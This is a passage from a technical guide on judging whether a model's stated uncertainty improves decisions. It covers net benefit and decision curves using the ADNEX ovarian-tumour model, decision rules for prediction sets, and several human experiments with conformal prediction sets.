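The threshold is about 65% for the cautious model and about 83% for a model with the estimated results of Claude Opus 5.5. As with F1, it depends on how good the model is and not on how much harm an error does.

Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for their own measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post and changed it to 2% the same day. Such figures can be compared with those of Artificial Analysis only if the questions and the denominator are the same. For example, the cautious model's 10 errors are 10% of all questions, 14% of the questions it answered and 25% of those it did not answer correctly.

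Even when its denominator is clear, a hallucination rate gives only one point on the curve of error against answer rate. To plot the rest of the curve, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each answer or has to repeat the test several times, stating a different penalty for wrong answers each time.

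## Testing whether stated uncertainty improves decisions

A model can give correct probabilities and still be useless to the person who acts on them. Suppose a model correctly divides women with an ovarian tumour into two equal groups, one with a 30% risk of malignancy and the other with a 70% risk. Its Brier score is 0.21, which beats the 0.25 for giving every woman 50%, and its AUROC is 0.70. But a surgeon who chooses advanced surgery whenever the risk is at least 10% will choose it for every woman, with or without the model. A surgeon with a threshold of 50% would use the same model to choose advanced surgery only for the women with a 70% risk.

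People may also misread a stated risk, ignore it, or overlook the right answer in a long list. Calculations on a test set can therefore show whether a model would lead to better choices if people followed it, but experiments with people are needed to see what they actually do.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with a malignant tumour, and H the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery to a woman with a benign one. If the probability of malignancy is p, the expected gain from choosing advanced surgery is

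p × B − (1 − p) × H.

The decision threshold t is the probability at which this gain is zero. Solving for it gives

t = H / (B + H), or equivalently H / B = t / (1 − t).

The threshold t is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if they are equal. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds between 5% and 40% for this decision. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and at 40%, up to 1.5.

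Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is recall + specificity − 1. If the probabilities are correct, this threshold equals the share of positive cases, which was 49% in the ADNEX study. A woman with a 45% risk of cancer would then get conservative surgery, although none of the clinicians' thresholds was that high.

### Net benefit

Net benefit applies the same weighting to a whole test set of n cases:

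net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t).

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443. A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of both policies that need no model.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
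| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using ADNEX instead of giving every woman advanced surgery avoids 296 unnecessary operations but misses 20 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary operations, so the net advantage is equivalent to avoiding 296 − (20 × 9) = 116 unnecessary operations, or about 13 per 100 women. Recalibration lowered F1 but hardly changed the net benefit (0.444).

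ADNEX and operating on everyone are policies for the same women, so they should be compared by the difference in their net benefit. The approximate 95% confidence interval for ADNEX's advantage runs from 0.004 to 0.025, entirely above zero, even though the interval for ADNEX's own net benefit, 0.411 to 0.475, includes the 0.428 from operating on everyone. Statisticians disagree about whether to report such intervals. In decision theory, a surgeon who has to choose now should take the option with the best expected result, even if the evidence for it is weak.

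### The decision curve

Surgeons and patients disagree about the threshold, so evaluators calculate net benefit at a range of thresholds and plot it as a decision curve. Each point on the curve uses a different threshold both to classify patients and to weight false positives.

The plot also shows the two policies that need no model. Operating on no one always has a net benefit of zero. The net benefit of advanced surgery for everyone falls from 0.458 at a threshold of 5% to 0.142 at 40%, and reaches zero where the threshold equals the share of malignant tumours. ADNEX's curve was above both lines at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so surgeons who disagree about the threshold within that range could still agree to use the model. If two models' curves cross, the better choice depends on the threshold.

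A decision curve can show that a model is harmful. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but reduce the net benefit at the 10% threshold to zero, below the 0.428 for operating on everyone.

Expected cost, a related measure, can hide this problem because, as Van Calster and colleagues define it, it uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost on the test data. With a cost of 9 for a missed cancer and 1 for an unnecessary operation, ADNEX's average cost at the 10% threshold was (9 × 20 + 164)/894 = 0.385. The lowest-cost threshold was 6% before recalibration and 15% after it, and the cost was 0.355 both times. Expected cost therefore measures what a hospital could achieve by adjusting the threshold, while net benefit measures what happens if surgeons use the stated probabilities as they are.

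### Acting on a prediction set

A prediction set contains no probabilities, so a doctor can't use it to calculate an expected gain. She can instead compare the worst outcome each action could have across the labels in the set. Suppose three actions have the following harms, in invented units.

| Action | Benign | Malignant | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 200 | 40 |
| Biopsy | 5 | 15 | 10 |
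| Operate | 30 | 5 | 30 |

If the set is {benign}, sending the patient home does no harm. If it is {benign, malignant}, the worst possible harm is 200 from sending the patient home, 15 from a biopsy and 30 from an operation, so a cautious doctor orders a biopsy. If it is {malignant}, the doctor operates.

With 95% coverage, the actual harm exceeds the worst harm for any diagnosis in the set for at most 5% of patients, because this can happen only when the set misses the true diagnosis. Like coverage, the 5% is an average over patients.

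Prediction sets give a doctor enough information to limit harm for a chosen share of patients. Suppose a hospital uses a rule that picks an action for each patient and states a limit on the harm, which holds for 95% of patients. For each patient, the diagnoses for which that action would keep harm within the limit form a prediction set. These sets have 95% coverage, meaning that they contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients. If the doctor then chooses the action with the least harmful worst case across each set, the new limit is at least as low as the original. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) also cites decision theory in support of the hypothesis that conformal sets are useful in high-stakes work.

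The argument is not a reason to prefer the smallest sets, because sets of the same size can limit the harm to different levels. With a biopsy, the harm is at most 10 for {benign, infection} and at most 15 for {benign, malignant}. A developer who knows the harms can take them into account when building the sets.

A doctor who wants the lowest average harm needs probabilities. Suppose a patient has a 96% chance of a benign tumour and a 4% chance of a malignant one. A biopsy has an expected harm of 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 15 = 5.4, compared with 0.04 × 200 = 8 for sending her home. The set {benign} is enough for 95% coverage, but a doctor who used only that set would send her home.

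*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that there is no well-defined best way to use a prediction set, whereas calibrated probabilities and known losses determine the best action. People may therefore use the same set in different ways. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme types of user. An expert verifier picks the true label whenever the set contains it, so the verifier's accuracy equals the coverage. A random guesser picks each label in the set with equal probability.

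Methods P and Q from the section on set size both have a mean size of 1.8 and 90% coverage, so the expert is right 90% of the time with either. The guesser is right about 63% of the time with method P, which gives more single labels, and between 50% and 55% of the time with method Q.

Unlikely labels in a prediction set can also mislead a cautious user. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. If one of those classes is serious, a doctor who plans for the worst case may order an unnecessary biopsy.

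### An experiment with image labels

Jessica Hullman describes an experiment from her laboratory in which prediction sets added little on ordinary images and helped somewhat on unfamiliar ones. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) report the full results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people online and divided them equally among four displays: no model, the model's top guess, its top ten guesses, or a conformal set with a 95% target. The two displays of guesses included the model's probabilities, but the conformal sets did not.

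Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels, and earned $0.25 for each correct answer. They could search for labels that the model had not suggested. Four of the images were ordinary photographs, and the other 12 had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, unlike anything in the model's training data. The researchers called an image hard if the model had given its true label a low probability.

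Overall accuracy was 41% without a model, 63% with the top guess, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any prediction. The differences between displays were larger for some types of image.

| Images | Mean set size | Top guess | Top ten | Prediction set | True label in top ten | True label in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% | 100% | 90% |
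| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% | 20% | 90% |

On easy unfamiliar images, all three displays always contained the true label, yet people did worst with prediction sets. The longer lists may have distracted them, or the lack of probabilities may have hurt, but the experiment does not show which. On ordinary images, the sets helped only when the image was hard and the set fairly small, and even then the error bars overlapped. When the image was hard and the set larger (52 labels on average), people using the sets were only 53% accurate.

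On hard, unfamiliar images, the prediction sets contained the true label far more often than the top-ten lists did, so part of their advantage may come from listing more labels rather than from how they express uncertainty. People shown the sets chose the right label only about half the time, even when 90% of the sets contained it. For the images with the largest sets, people without a model did just as well, at 52%.

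These results may depend on which images were chosen, because each combination of familiarity, difficulty and set size had only ten images and the error bars do not account for that selection. Larger sets should mean harder images, yet people working without a model were right on 52% of the hard unfamiliar images with larger sets and 24% of those with smaller sets. The sets also kept most of their coverage on the unfamiliar images, as Hullman points out, so the experiment does not show what happens when a stated 95% coverage is badly wrong.

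### Lists with equal coverage

A fairer test of prediction sets compares them with fixed-length lists that contain the true label equally often. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran this test as a randomised trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). They gave people no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set that contained the true label about as often. Nobody saw the model's probabilities.

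The trial had three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying names in sentences. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels, and 50 people tried each combination of task and display. Participants could choose labels outside the set.

| Task | Mean set size | Gain over no help | Gain over top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
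| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are differences in average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between participants. All six were statistically significant. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the top three. The sets helped most when they contained a single label.

Cresswell and colleagues correctly treated each person's accuracy as one observation. If 50 people each give 50 answers, there are 2,500 answers, but those from the same person are correlated, so counting them all as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

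The trial shows that prediction sets of varying size can be better than lists of fixed length, but it does not show that they are better than stated probabilities. The sets also did not always lead to the best available decision. On emotions, people with prediction sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model's top label. The model alone was also more accurate than they were on names. On objects, even people without help did better than the model.

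### Forcing people to choose from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be allowed to choose a label outside the prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and give a different label. People were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

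The strict version led to higher accuracy at all the error levels that gave competitive results. In the lenient version, people seldom benefited from being free to choose a label outside the set. They found the true label outside the set less often than they answered wrongly when the true label was in it.

In the strict version,

accuracy = coverage × share of right answers when the set contains the true label.

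Suppose 95% of prediction sets contain the true label, and people pick it from those sets 80% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 76%. If smaller sets contain the true label only 88% of the time, but people then pick it 92% of the time, accuracy rises to 81%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez confirmed that, except on easy images, people choose better from smaller sets when the sets contain the true label. They therefore chose the error level that gave people the highest accuracy, instead of fixing it in advance.

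Restricting people's choices can also cause new errors. If people answer 760 of 1,000 cases correctly without the system and 860 with it, the system may have corrected 140 wrong answers and spoiled 40 right ones. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to limit how often a system spoils right answers. Data from two experiments with people showed a trade-off between this harm and accuracy. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead starts with the person's own set of possible answers and combines it with the model's set.

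*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, applied the strict approach to a series of decisions. It had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible moves, and players could choose only from those with scores close to the best. They did about 30% better than unaided players but just over 2% better than the agent alone, so most of the gain could have come from following the agent. The sets of moves were not conformal and had no coverage guarantee, so the result supports narrowing people's choices but provides little evidence about conformal prediction.

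### Why the results differ

The experiments with labels differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| Study | Possible labels | Set size | Choice outside the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | averages from 3 to 91, by type of image | allowed | sets helped mainly on hard images |
| Cresswell and colleagues | 10 or 20 | averages from 1.7 to 2.5, by task | allowed | sets beat the top three on every task |
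| Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez | 16 | varied with the error level | allowed in one version | people did better when they had to use the set |

Set size is a likely reason. A person can check two labels in seconds but may give up before the end of a list of 60. Cresswell and colleagues tested this by increasing the mean set size on the emotions task from 2.49 to 2.77 at the same target coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but the standard errors were 1.2 and 1.3 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

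Whether it helps to show people a set of possible answers also depends on how difficult the task is. If the model's top guess is usually wrong, the set gives people a chance to recognise an answer they would not have thought of, but if that guess is nearly always right, the extra answers only add ways to go wrong.

Both studies let participants choose a label outside the set, so that freedom cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues found smaller benefits than Cresswell and colleagues. But Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every choice, which let participants learn how far to trust the sets. Their participants picked a label from the set in 92% to 99% of cases, close to the stated coverage. Hospital doctors often learn the true diagnosis much later, if at all, so they may learn less well how far to trust the sets.

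### What a trial adds to offline measures

Coverage and set size don't measure how people use a prediction set. In the image-labelling experiment, sets with 90% coverage led to about 50% accuracy on hard, unfamiliar images, which only a trial could reveal. A trial can also show whether people become slower, rely too much on wrong predictions, or give wrong answers where they would have been right without help. Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect on speed.

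Asking people how useful they find a display can't replace measuring their decisions. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much of their possible earnings they would pay to use their display again. On average, they offered $1.78 for prediction sets, $1.84 for the top ten guesses and $1.70 for the top guess. But prediction sets had raised average earnings by only about $0.98 compared with having no model, and the other displays had raised them slightly less.

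To isolate the effect of stated uncertainty, an evaluator should compare people who see a prediction with people who see the same prediction and its uncertainty. If the first group saw no prediction, the measured effect would include the benefit of the prediction itself. The evaluator should also report the model's accuracy on its own, in case people's decisions are less accurate than its predictions.

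The trial can then weigh errors by the actual harm they do. Suppose doctors assess 1,000 women, of whom 100 have a malignant tumour. When the model gives only a label, the doctors choose advanced surgery for 90 women with malignant tumours and 200 with benign ones. When it also states a risk, they choose it for 94 and 220. Accuracy falls from 79.0% to 77.4%, but net benefit at a 10% threshold rises from 0.068 to 0.070, because four more treated cancers outweigh 20 more unnecessary operations.

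This net benefit, unlike one calculated from the model's probabilities, does not assume that doctors follow the threshold. If surgeons still gave advanced surgery to a random half of the women whose risk ADNEX put below 10%, the model would lose half its advantage over giving everyone advanced surgery.

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, and their tasks needed no specialist training. Doctors may be better at rejecting implausible labels, or more inclined to trust their first impression. Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions but says it is hard to get access to doctors.
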